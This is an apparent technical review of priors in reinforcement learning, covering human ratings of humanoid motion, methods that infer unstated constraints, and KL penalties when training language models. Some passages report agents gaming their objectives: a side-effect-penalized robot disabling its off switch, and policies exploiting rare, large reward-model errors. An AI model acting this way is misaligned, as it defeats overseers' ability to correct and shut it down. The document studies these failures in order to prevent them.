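Meta Motivo and TD3 differ in more than the prior, because TD3 optimized each reward directly, while Meta Motivo only converted it into a code. A method that optimizes a reward less thoroughly may avoid extreme movements because its search never reaches them. A cleaner test would use the same algorithm with and without the prior. This could be done by comparing TD3 with and without an added style reward. Tirinzoni and colleagues' method wouldn't work for this test, because the humanoid barely stands without recordings.

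The choice of videos may also have affected the result. The researchers trained three TD3 policies per task and showed the one with the highest score. If the highest-scoring policies also tend to look the strangest, this made TD3 look worse, although most users would also choose the policy with the highest score. The gap between 83% and 4% is probably too large for this to explain, but the exact figures depend on which policy Meta Motivo was compared with. Meta Motivo looked more human than TD3, but it is possible that neither looked very human.

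The raters also judged short clips of a simulated body. An episode on the reward tasks lasted 10 seconds, which is too short to show whether a character would repeat itself for minutes. A video of a simulation doesn't show motor noise, heat or wear.

Finally, human-likeness is only a proxy for acceptability. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) argues that people expect a humanoid to be predictable, understandable and safe, and that an observer should be able to anticipate its goal and timing from its movement. A convincing drunken stagger would score well on human-likeness but badly on all of these qualities. Designers who care about them have to ask raters about them separately.

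### Including real human movement in the test

Ratings are easier to interpret if some of the clips show recorded human motion, because even that rarely gets full marks. In *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026), 62 people gave motion capture an average of 3.58 out of 5 for naturalness. Two methods of generating motion scored 3.11 and 2.95. The better method was within half a point of real movement, though its score might look mediocre without that comparison.

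*Towards Motion Turing Test* (2026) made this comparison for commercial humanoid robots. Li, Liu and colleagues collected 500 five-second clips of people and 500 of robots, and converted them all to the same plain body model so that raters could not recognize a robot by its metal shell. Thirty people scored every clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a person). The researchers dropped five raters whose scores were inconsistent with the rest.

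| Action | People | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 4.18 | 2.63 |
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 |

The gap was much larger for fast movements than for sitting or walking, so a robot that passes a walking test may still look robotic when it jumps. Simulated robots scored higher than real ones, but the simulated clips showed recorded human motion converted to a robot's body, so the difference may come from the source of the motion as well as the hardware.

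Raters don't always prefer real human movement, though. In *Assessment of human-likeness and naturalness of interceptive arm reaching movement*, Chiovetto, Mukovskiy and colleagues showed people an animated robot reaching with its arm. Some movements were recordings of people, and others came from three control algorithms. The raters judged the smoothest movements, not the human ones, the most natural and human-like. A policy could therefore impress raters by moving more smoothly than people do.

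Retargeting can also make the human clips look less natural. In *ECHO-G* (2026), 45 people watched animations of a Unitree G1 gesturing as it spoke. They rated human motion retargeted to the robot 2.67 out of 5 for human-likeness, and motion generated by the paper's method 3.45. This could mean that the generated gestures were excellent or that the retargeting was poor. Also showing the same human clip on a human body would help to tell which.

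*Reality Check* (2026) found that an avatar's appearance affected how raters compared different kinds of motion, although the motion itself affected their ratings much more. Every clip in a comparison should therefore use the same body, ideally the one that people will eventually see.

### Automatic measures of how motion looks

People are too slow to rate every version of a policy, so researchers have trained models to predict their judgments. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* introduced MotionCritic, a model trained on people's choices of the best or worst of four generated motions. In *PP-Motion*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on the same choices and a measure of physical error.

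The physical error is the distance between the original motion and the closest version managed by a simulated body, which was trained with reinforcement learning to follow that motion. This gives a graded score, but a motion can also score badly because the simulated body learned it poorly.

The table shows how often each measure agreed with people about which of two motions was better, where guessing would give 50%. The last column shows each measure's correlation with physical quality on motions from the first generator. Zhao and colleagues trained their model on motions from that generator but none from the second.

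| Measure | Agreement with people, first generator | Agreement with people, second generator | Correlation with physical quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-Motion | 85% | 69% | 0.73 |
| MotionCritic | 85% | 68% | 0.33 |
| Foot-contact rule | 65% | 66% | 0.44 |
| Floating | 55% | 55% | 0.38 |
| Foot skating | 52% | 57% | 0.22 |
| Ground penetration | 51% | 57% | 0.17 |

On the first generator, the learned measures agreed with people much more often than the simple rules did, but on the second, a fixed rule about foot contact did almost as well. A new policy is also an unfamiliar source of motion, so agreement with people will probably be closer to the second column of percentages than the first.

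Adding the physical error to training made little difference to agreement with people. The gain over MotionCritic was 0.1 percentage points on the first generator and about one point on the second, or roughly seven pairs out of 600. The main benefit of adding the error was a much higher correlation with physical quality.

People can be very consistent in judging whether motion looks natural. In *PhyMotion* (2026), annotators compared pairs of generated videos of people and agreed 97% of the time about which motion looked more like a real human action. The motion score from an existing automatic measure correlated at only 0.16 with their judgments, so disagreement among people can't explain why that measure did so badly.

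Evidence on using general-purpose AI models as judges is mixed. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and human raters ranked three methods of generating videos of four-legged robots in the same order for naturalness. But three methods have only six possible orders, so a match is weak evidence. Li, Liu and colleagues found several general-purpose models inadequate at the harder task of scoring each clip. A small network trained on the human ratings did better. As mentioned earlier, other researchers found that video models favored jerky movement, the opposite of what Chiovetto and colleagues found in people.

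A designer can also train a new discriminator purely as a test. *I-Robot* presents a classifier that uses only body poses to distinguish people from humanoid robots, with data from 38 kinds of robot. If such a classifier often mistakes a policy's movement for a person's, that is evidence that the movement looks natural. If it rarely does, the result is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be detecting the robot's proportions or joints rather than a fault in its movement.

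### Smooth, possible and natural are different things

Other measures are formulas that need no human ratings. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*. Because muscles activate smoothly, it uses the fourth derivative of each joint's position over time, which is the rate at which jerk changes. Lower values are meant to indicate more natural movement.

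The fourth derivative is extremely sensitive to fast shaking. For a regular oscillation, its peak is:

peak = size × (2π × frequency)⁴

The quantity this measure averages peaks 100 times higher for a 1 mm tremor at 10 cycles per second than for a 10 cm swing at one cycle per second. The measure would therefore detect a vibrating robot easily, but it would also pick up measurement noise. The published formula averages signed values, which largely cancel in a back-and-forth movement. Averaging their magnitudes instead would avoid this.

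Chang and colleagues argue from physiology that the measure matches human perception, but a designer should check that claim against some human ratings before relying on it. The measure also has no universal threshold. Motions produced by the same method averaged about 16 on one dataset and 184 on another. A character that stands still, or slides smoothly across the floor without moving its legs, would get an excellent score.

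A motion can pass one kind of test and fail another. Zhao and colleagues show one motion that looks realistic but makes the simulated body fall over, and another that looks strange but runs without trouble. In one pair of motions they compared, people preferred the one with floating and sliding feet to a more physically plausible one.

Physical measures of this kind are less informative about a policy trained in a physics simulator. The simulator already prevents most floating and ground penetration, and any movement the policy makes there is possible by definition. *HumanScore* (2026) similarly notes that models that generate human motion rarely violate biomechanical limits, because they learned from real movement. Changing the physics is a more demanding test for a simulated policy.

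### Trying the policy on a real robot

Running a policy on a real robot can reveal tricks that depend on errors in the simulator. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo et al., 2025) adapted Meta Motivo's method to a real Unitree G1 and used a single trained policy for all of its real-world tests. The robot danced, sat down, crouched and walked backward with its arms raised. It recovered from a hard push with one step and stood up again after someone pulled it to the ground.

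The recordings alone were not enough for this, so the researchers also used domain randomization, gave the policy a history of its recent states and actions, and added penalties for undesirable behavior such as reaching the joint limits. In simulation, the version built for the real robot scored 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealized version with complete information and fixed physics. The real robot's policy was sensitive to changes in its body. With 4 kg attached to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within five seconds. After the researchers searched for a better code, it stayed balanced for more than 15 seconds.

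Li, Luo and colleagues describe the robot's recoveries as natural and human-like, but their real-world evaluation was qualitative and covered a few selected tasks. A successful transfer shows that the movement is physically possible and robust enough for the hardware, but raters still need to judge whether it looks natural. *PhysMoDPO* (2026) both ran generated motions on a G1 and asked 20 people to choose between videos based on smoothness, stability and how well the motion matched the instruction.

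### A test protocol

1. **Train matched policies.** Use the same algorithm, task reward and training budget with and without the prior, and repeat each with several random seeds. Pick the runs to show at random, not by their reward.
2. **Include difficult moments.** Film starting, stopping, standing still, turning, falling and getting up, as well as steady walking. Add a few clips of a minute or more to reveal repetition.
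3. **Add human recordings.** Show them on the same body as the policies. If that body is a robot's, also show some on a human body to check the retargeting.
4. **Ask separate questions.** Show unlabeled pairs side by side in random positions. Ask whether each agent did the task, which one moved more naturally, and which one people would be comfortable standing next to. Allow "both" and "neither", and include a few obvious pairs to check that raters are paying attention.
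5. **Report results by task.** Fifty answers about one pair of videos are not fifty independent tests of the policy. An average can also hide a behavior that always looks wrong.
6. **Check automatic measures against the ratings.** Calculate smoothness, foot sliding, energy use and a learned perceptual score for the same clips. Use only those that agree with the raters to screen later versions.
7. **Change the physics.** Run the policy in a second simulator and then, if it is safe, on the robot. Film the robot and repeat the ratings.
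8. **Keep one test out of training.** Once a measure becomes part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit it, so the next round needs a different measure or new raters.

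## Inferring unstated constraints beyond movement

A robot trained on motion capture might walk naturally and still knock over a vase, because its style reward scores only how its body moves. To get the robot to avoid the vase without an explicit rule, the designer needs another source of information about what people want.

Researchers have tried to infer unstated constraints from the reward function itself, the state of a room, the routes people take and the options an action leaves open. Most of their tests used simulations, many on small grids.

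### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of only dirt, grass and targets. The reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive into lava when it later comes across some.

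Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that Alice was more likely to write a reward if it led to good behavior in her tests:

probability of the written reward, given the true reward ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in the tests by a robot following the written reward)

The constant β is higher for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The tests had no lava, so a value of −10 for lava would have produced the same test behavior as 0 or +10. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava's true value.

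Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose, in an invented example, that those three values are equally likely, a shortcut crosses one square of lava, and going around loses 4 points. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes the average takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot plan for the worst of the rewards it considers plausible. In the worst case the shortcut loses 10 points, so the robot goes around.

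On test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 raw sensor readings, which followed a different pattern on lava. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target.

The same reasoning would protect a vase if Alice's tests had no vases. The robot would also avoid a new doormat and, as the researchers acknowledge, a giant pot of gold. If a vase had been in the test room and Alice had overlooked the robot breaking it, the method would count her reward as evidence that she didn't mind.

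The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, and that designers make simple, random mistakes. If the robot represented terrain by its color values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express "avoid lava".

### Reading preferences from the state of a room

An unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been careful around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use this kind of evidence to fill gaps in a written reward. Their algorithm considers what Alice might have done before the robot arrived:

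probability of the current state, given Alice's reward = sum of the probabilities of all past action sequences that end in that state

It looks for the reward that makes the current state most likely, then adds that reward to the written one.

Suppose a person who is indifferent to the vase has a 10% chance of breaking it each day, and a careful person has a 0.1% chance. The vase has a 4% chance of surviving 30 days with the indifferent person and a 97% chance with the careful one. An intact vase is therefore about 23 times as likely if the person is careful. If neither person ever goes near the vase, its survival is not evidence either way.

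Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with two simpler approaches. One penalizes any change to the room's features, and the other penalizes making states harder to reach. The table shows whether the robot did what Alice wanted.

| Situation | Penalize any change | Penalize lost reachability | Infer from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A toy train is running and could break | No | Yes | Yes |
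| Alice has been collecting apples, and the written reward is zero | No | No | Yes |
| The train needs a new battery, which the reward doesn't mention | No | No | Yes |
| A vase stands where Alice never walked | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot that penalized any change broke the train to stop it from moving. In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted it to keep running.

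The last row shows the method's main weakness. The robot knew where Alice had started, and no sensible route from there passed the vase, so it learned almost nothing about vases and broke this one. When it didn't know her starting point, it also considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it avoided the vase.

The algorithm requires a model of how actions change the world, because without one it can't infer what Alice caused. It also relies on features that the researchers chose by hand. And it can't detect preferences that are satisfied without anyone's effort, such as people's preference for oxygen in the air.

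### Inferring rules from detours

When people repeatedly take a longer route, there may be a rule against the shorter one. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, search for such rules. They assume that the robot knows what people were trying to do, such as keep a walk short, and that people choose a route with probability proportional to exp(reward). The best rule is then:

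best rule = the candidate that forbids the most probable set of routes, without forbidding any route that people took

Here "most probable" means the routes people would most likely have taken if there were no rule. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps, the way around a vase takes 12, and each step subtracts 1 point from the reward. Without a rule, a person would go around with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, and the chance of five people all doing so is about 1 in 40,000. A rule against entering the vase's square would explain these detours, but a rule against entering a far corner would explain almost nothing, because nobody would have walked there anyway.

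The algorithm adds the best rule, recalculates and repeats until another rule would barely improve the match with the observed routes. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated routes, it recovered the rules that had affected those routes. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because that move led away from the goal and the routes would not have included it even without the ban.

Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had learned the walkers' reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three squares outside it.

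Researchers make a strong assumption when they treat the reward as known in advance. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they do this because different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behavior. For example, someone who walks around a rug may be obeying a rule against stepping on it or may prefer the view from the window.

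Later methods replace the list of candidate rules with a neural network. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes training a constraint as a classifier that separates the states the learner visits from those the expert visits. AMP's discriminator separates the agent's movement from recordings in much the same way.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, make small changes to an expert's actions and use a learned model to predict the outcome. If a change would have earned more reward, they train a network to treat the resulting behavior as forbidden. This inference is valid if the expert is optimal, because an optimal expert would have taken any better option the rules allowed.

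In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, averaged 0.43, even though it also received data that could include violations. On five simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the new constraints committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE. However, the method may learn a rule against a shortcut that an expert failed to notice.

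### Penalizing side effects

A robot can also avoid some damage without inferring anyone's preferences. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose in *Conservative Agency*, penalizes actions that change how well the robot could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Q(state, action) is the most reward the robot could expect to earn from it after taking that action. The formulas are:

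penalty = sum over auxiliary rewards of |Q(state, action) − Q(state, doing nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / (sum over auxiliary rewards of Q(state, doing nothing))

Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, each with a value of 10 if the robot does nothing, and breaking a vase lowers one of them to 4. The penalty is 6, and dividing it by the do-nothing total of 30 gives 0.2. With the researchers' default λ of 0.67, breaking the vase reduces the robot's reward by about 0.13.

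The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, where the robot could do harm by, for example, wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. The full version avoided the side effect in all five. They normally used 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough. Random rewards probably work because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others, including the one the designer forgot.

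The choice of comparison matters as much as the auxiliary rewards. When the researchers compared the robot's situation with what it would have been had the robot never acted, the robot rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be destroyed. When they penalized only losses of ability, it disabled its off switch, because staying on made it more able to pursue other goals. The version that passed every test compares acting with not acting at each step and penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. That version needed a perfect model of the environment to look several steps ahead.

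The weight λ also has to suit the task. When λ was above 1, the robot never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every other opportunity. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes λ as fixed for a given implementation, so someone has to decide in advance how cautious the robot should be.

This approach assumes that harm changes what the robot can do. Shah and colleagues object that such penalties also discourage irreversible changes that people want, such as using up a battery to run the train. The penalties also largely miss harm that leaves the robot's options unchanged. For example, a robot that read a private letter and put it back would incur almost no penalty.

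### Working out what the user expected

People may also leave out a rule because they are wrong about what the robot can do. Someone who thinks a robot can't jump has no reason to forbid it from jumping on the table. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) therefore ask in *Expectation Alignment* what the user must have expected when writing the reward.

An expectation is represented as a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. The limit is zero for a state the robot should avoid, while a goal state must be visited with a frequency above zero. A reward is misspecified if a policy that is optimal under it violates an expectation in the robot's actual environment.

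In one example, a robot can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has them mixed up. Any reward that looks right to the user makes the robot press the wrong switch, so no single "true" reward works in both the user's picture of the world and the real one. But the user's expectation that the robot will end up safe still applies in the real world.

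Their algorithm has four steps:

1. In the user's picture of the environment, find every state that no optimal policy would visit. Any of these might be forbidden.
2. Find every state that all optimal policies would visit. Any of these might be a goal.
3. In the real environment, look for a policy that avoids the first set and visits the second.
4. If there isn't one, ask the user about the states causing the conflict, update the sets and try again.

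Suppose a user expects the robot to go down the hall, but the hall is blocked. The robot would ask before crossing the living room, where the vase is, because the user never expected it to go there.

On five types of grid with up to 144 squares, the algorithm asked a simulated user between 1 and 14 questions on average and took less than four minutes. The simulated user always answered correctly. A modified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. This is weak evidence against the original inverse reward design, because the modified version skipped the probability calculation and could not ask questions.

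The hardest assumption to meet is that the robot already knows what the user believes about the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the robot could learn this separately.

### Why movement is an easier case

Recorded motion is a good source for a prior partly because every moment of it contains relevant evidence. Even a very short clip of a dog shows how it coordinates its legs. Evidence about how people treat fragile objects or other people's property can be much rarer, because a person could walk for an hour without passing either.

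Suppose 100 recorded walks include two in which a vase is within reach, and both people leave it standing. If a careless person had an even chance of knocking it over, two careless people would still leave both vases standing a quarter of the time. We would learn a lot from the recordings about how people walk but little about how they treat vases.

Agents may not learn safe behavior from safe demonstrations, even in places full of hazards. For *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded people controlling simulated robots from a keyboard. They collected 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks, and the people never violated a safety rule. The table shows the average safety cost per episode for people and for three kinds of trained agent. The second kind learned from a discriminator similar to the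 one in GAIL.

| Task | Task reward only | Discriminator reward | Papadopoulos and Vouros's method | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals among obstacles | 49 | 45 | 34 | 0 |
| Circling within a boundary | 392 | 34 | 29 | 0 |
| Pressing buttons | 299 | 98 | 70 | 0 |
| Pushing an object | 245 | 88 | 57 | 0 |

All the trained agents still violated the rules, including those trained with two other constraint-inference methods. On three of the four tasks, agents trained with Papadopoulos and Vouros's method also earned less than half the task reward that people earned. Rarity can't fully explain this, because these tasks have many hazards. The agents probably also got into situations that the careful demonstrators had avoided, and the recordings did not show how to get out of them.

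Choosing which demonstrations to collect could help with rarity. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. For the vase, that would mean asking people to walk between two points on either side of it.

Social rules also depend on context that a recording may not include. Taking a coat from a hook involves the same movement whoever owns the coat, so a discriminator that receives only joint angles can't enforce a rule about ownership. Consent is harder still, because it may depend on something a person said ten minutes earlier, and the person can withdraw it at any time. To learn about consent, an agent would need records of what people agreed to, including cases where the same action was welcome in one context and unwelcome in another.

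Breaking a social rule often earns more reward than moving strangely. The robot dog gained so little by vibrating its legs that a modest style reward could outweigh the gain. But property and consent matter most to people when someone could gain by ignoring them. As with KL penalties, a large enough reward will outweigh a prior of fixed strength, so a designer who has inferred such a rule should probably enforce it as a hard limit.

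The table summarizes which expectations each source seems able to supply.

| Source | Expectations it can supply | Expectations it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Energy costs and recorded motion | Gait, posture, effort | Anything that depends on ownership or permission |
| The written reward and its test situations | Caution around anything new | Which new things are harmless or good |
| The state of a room | Care for things people could easily have disturbed | Rules whose violation leaves no trace, such as privacy |
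| People's routes and actions | Rules that people follow at some cost to themselves | Rules that nobody was tempted to break |
| Side-effect penalties | Avoiding damage that closes off options | Harm that leaves options open |
| The user's expectations | Asking before doing something the user did not foresee | Rules about things the user is wrong to think the robot knows |

### Whether a prior is just another specification

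A skeptic could say that these methods only move the specification into the choice of data, features and weights. Whoever makes those choices still determines the behavior, just as someone who trains a character on zombie clips has chosen to make it shamble.

The methods give this objection some support. Scobee and Sastry warn that if their algorithm can choose any set of states and actions to forbid, it will forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do, so the designer has to narrow the candidates first. Shah and colleagues gave their robot a feature that counted broken vases, so someone had already thought of vases, and the algorithm only had to infer whether Alice minded breaking them.

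A prior is a kind of specification that doesn't have to list every case. Turner and colleagues' random auxiliary rewards discouraged the robot from harming crates or people, though nobody wrote them with either in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot avoided lava without a lava feature. In movement, a few seconds of dog clips replaced 13 hand-written terms. A prior saves more work when its designer needs to know less about the missing expectation. A method that needs a vase counter saves little, while one that works from raw sensor readings or random goals can cover cases that nobody foresaw.

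An implicit prior saves engineers from writing out every constraint, but its gaps are harder to find. An engineer can read a list of penalties and notice that collisions are missing, but usually has to test the agent to find out what is missing from hours of recordings or a set of random goals.

### Whether people's conduct is a good standard

Recordings show what people do, which is not always what they think anyone should do. Drivers speed, and people leave dirty dishes in the sink. A method that treats behavior as evidence of preferences can learn these habits too.

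Scobee and Sastry's method is especially vulnerable to demonstrators' mistakes because it never selects a rule that a demonstrator broke. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and one recorded driver does 110, the method can't learn the limit, even if every other driver obeys it. A robot that infers its owner's preferences from the state of the kitchen could similarly conclude that the owner wants dishes left in the sink.

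People also act on mistaken beliefs. For example, someone may walk around a floor because she wrongly thinks it is wet. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that because people can have false beliefs and biases, a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. Its method infers beliefs, biases and preferences together, and keeps several explanations when the evidence doesn't single one out.

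The objection matters less for movement, because most people's ordinary walk is acceptable and a designer can spot a bad clip by watching it. But a recording of someone breaking a promise may look normal to a viewer who never heard the promise.

One remedy is to use only careful demonstrators, but whoever selects them must already know the rules well enough to recognize a violation. Another is to ask people to judge behavior instead of recording their own, since a driver who speeds might still choose a run that stays within the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers constraints from people's choices between pairs of runs, which are easier to collect than demonstrations.

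These choices can mix safety with other aims, such as speed. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) tries to learn from such mixed preferences without labels that separate the task from safety. Raters can express standards that people don't live up to, but they can only judge the situations they are shown.

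## Keeping language models close to human text

Recordings of movement contain little evidence about ownership, promises or consent, but people write about all three. A language model learns from a huge body of human text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). To predict well, it has to learn how people answer questions, apologize and turn down requests, as well as how they spell. The trained model can then act as a prior that covers many more expectations than one learned from recordings of walking.

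Developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward often arrives only when the reply is complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. For math and coding problems, a program can check the answer instead. These rewards are underspecified too. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a math problem gives a correct answer the same score whether the reasoning is clear or gibberish.

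To preserve what the reward leaves out, developers often add a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. As with the robot's two gaits, the best policy's probability for each reply is the reference policy's probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

### What the reference policy supplies

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and any reply containing "Canberra" earns a reward of 1. The reference policy gives a probability of 30% to "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and one in a million to the word "Canberra" repeated fifty times. Both replies earn the same reward, so the best policy still produces the sentence 300,000 times as often, however small β is, without a separate reward for grammar, relevance or manners.

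*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies the Bayesian reading described earlier. It treats the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence, so training approximates the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's complete run instead of a single reply.

Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward, and it would still be a problem, because a model that always told the best story would be a poor storyteller. They cite earlier work on translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks in which maximizing reward made text less fluent and less varied.

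This interpretation separates choosing a target from training the model to reach it. For a chatbot that must never curse, the target could be the reference policy with every cursing reply removed and the relative probabilities of the other replies unchanged. This is a limit of the kind discussed earlier, and it preserves the model's other habits. Training may still miss the target even if it is well chosen.

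A prior learned from human text also includes people's faults. Korbak and colleagues list offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty among the things models pick up, and a KL penalty preserves these faults along with the desirable traits. The developer needs a reward that identifies the faults and is strong enough to outweigh the prior. The Bayesian view gives little help in choosing that strength, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

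### The penalty and the starting point

The KL penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved the same distance from the original model. It cites experiments in which, at a given KL divergence, the penalty increased the reward the model was trained on but not the true reward, meaning what people wanted.

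A model can stay close to human text without a penalty for drifting away because it starts there. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that the model produces, and at first these resemble the text it learned from. Common algorithms also limit how far each update moves the policy. If the model stays close mainly because of where it starts, though, the prior should weaken as training gets longer.

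### A model that mixed English and Chinese

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a long training run with a very weak penalty. Its researchers trained R1-Zero from a base model, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. They used no examples of human reasoning because they suspected these would limit what the model could discover.

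R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, mainly those two.

The value of β was 0.001. Suppose that mixing languages raised the share of correct answers by one percentage point, and that training could change only how often the model mixed them. The average reward for mixing would be 0.01 higher, and the best policy would multiply the odds of mixing by:

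exp(0.01 / 0.001) = e^10, or about 22,000

Even a habit that the base model almost never showed could become common. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer discouraged drift that had already happened. If each 400-step round reached its best policy, the 26 rounds in R1-Zero's training would have the same effect as one round with β at 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. These figures are illustrative, since real training does not reach the best policy and DeepSeek's algorithm rescales the rewards. Still, a penalty this weak can do little more than decide between responses with nearly equal rewards.

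For R1, the successor, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. It also added a reward for using one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek rewarded a chain of thought according to the fraction of its words that were in the target language. When the target was English, a chain of thought with 900 English words out of 1,000 would receive a reward of 0.9. DeepSeek reports that this reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance, but kept it because people find the result more readable.

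Roboticists make the same repair when they add a penalty for a dragging foot. The new term is also incomplete, since a chain of thought made of English words in a meaningless order would get the full reward. The examples of human-like reasoning probably help more with such cases, because they show what readable reasoning looks like without defining it.

The small loss of performance also suggests that more readable and less readable reasoning were not quite equally accurate. If they had been, even a weak preference for one language would not have reduced performance. A person therefore had to decide that readable reasoning was worth the loss.

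DeepSeek also limited how long it trained R1 on rewards based on people's preferences. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit errors in the reward model.

### Rare but enormous errors

A stronger KL penalty would have kept R1-Zero closer to its base model. But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good behavior if the reward has the wrong kind of error.

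Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the true value of a reply plus an error. The error can be light-tailed, meaning extreme values are exponentially rare, or heavy-tailed, meaning they are more common. If it is heavy-tailed, a policy can behave like the reference policy almost all the time and occasionally produce a reply whose reward is hugely inflated by error. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

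For example, suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case. A new policy raises that chance to 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average reward.

| Error size t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
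| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same reward for almost no penalty by making its errors rarer and larger. Users would then get replies no better than the reference policy's, however high the average reward. The penalty stays near 10 with the light tail because large errors were already so improbable.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open-source reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but would gain only about 0.02 in reward, so exploiting these reward models in this way would not be worthwhile.

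This is reassuring about those two models, but less so about reward models in general. The proof that a KL penalty gives good results with light tails also assumes that the error is independent of the reply's true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long replies makes errors that depend on the reply. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

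Capping the reward removes the heavy tail. A grading program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise can be wrong by at most 1. But when β is 0.001, an error of 1, such as when a faulty program passes every test, is still more than large enough to overcome the prior.

### When the reference policy has to guess

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how well the reference policy represents the people it is meant to imitate. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a KL penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the reference policy is a Bayesian predictor of what a trusted person would do.

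The difficulty arises in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the trusted person would never take a certain action, but the predictor's training data included nothing like the current situation. The predictor can't rule the action out, so it might assign the action a probability of one in a thousand. The agent's penalty for taking the action is then β × log(1,000), or about 6.9β. If the person's true policy were the reference, the penalty would be infinite.

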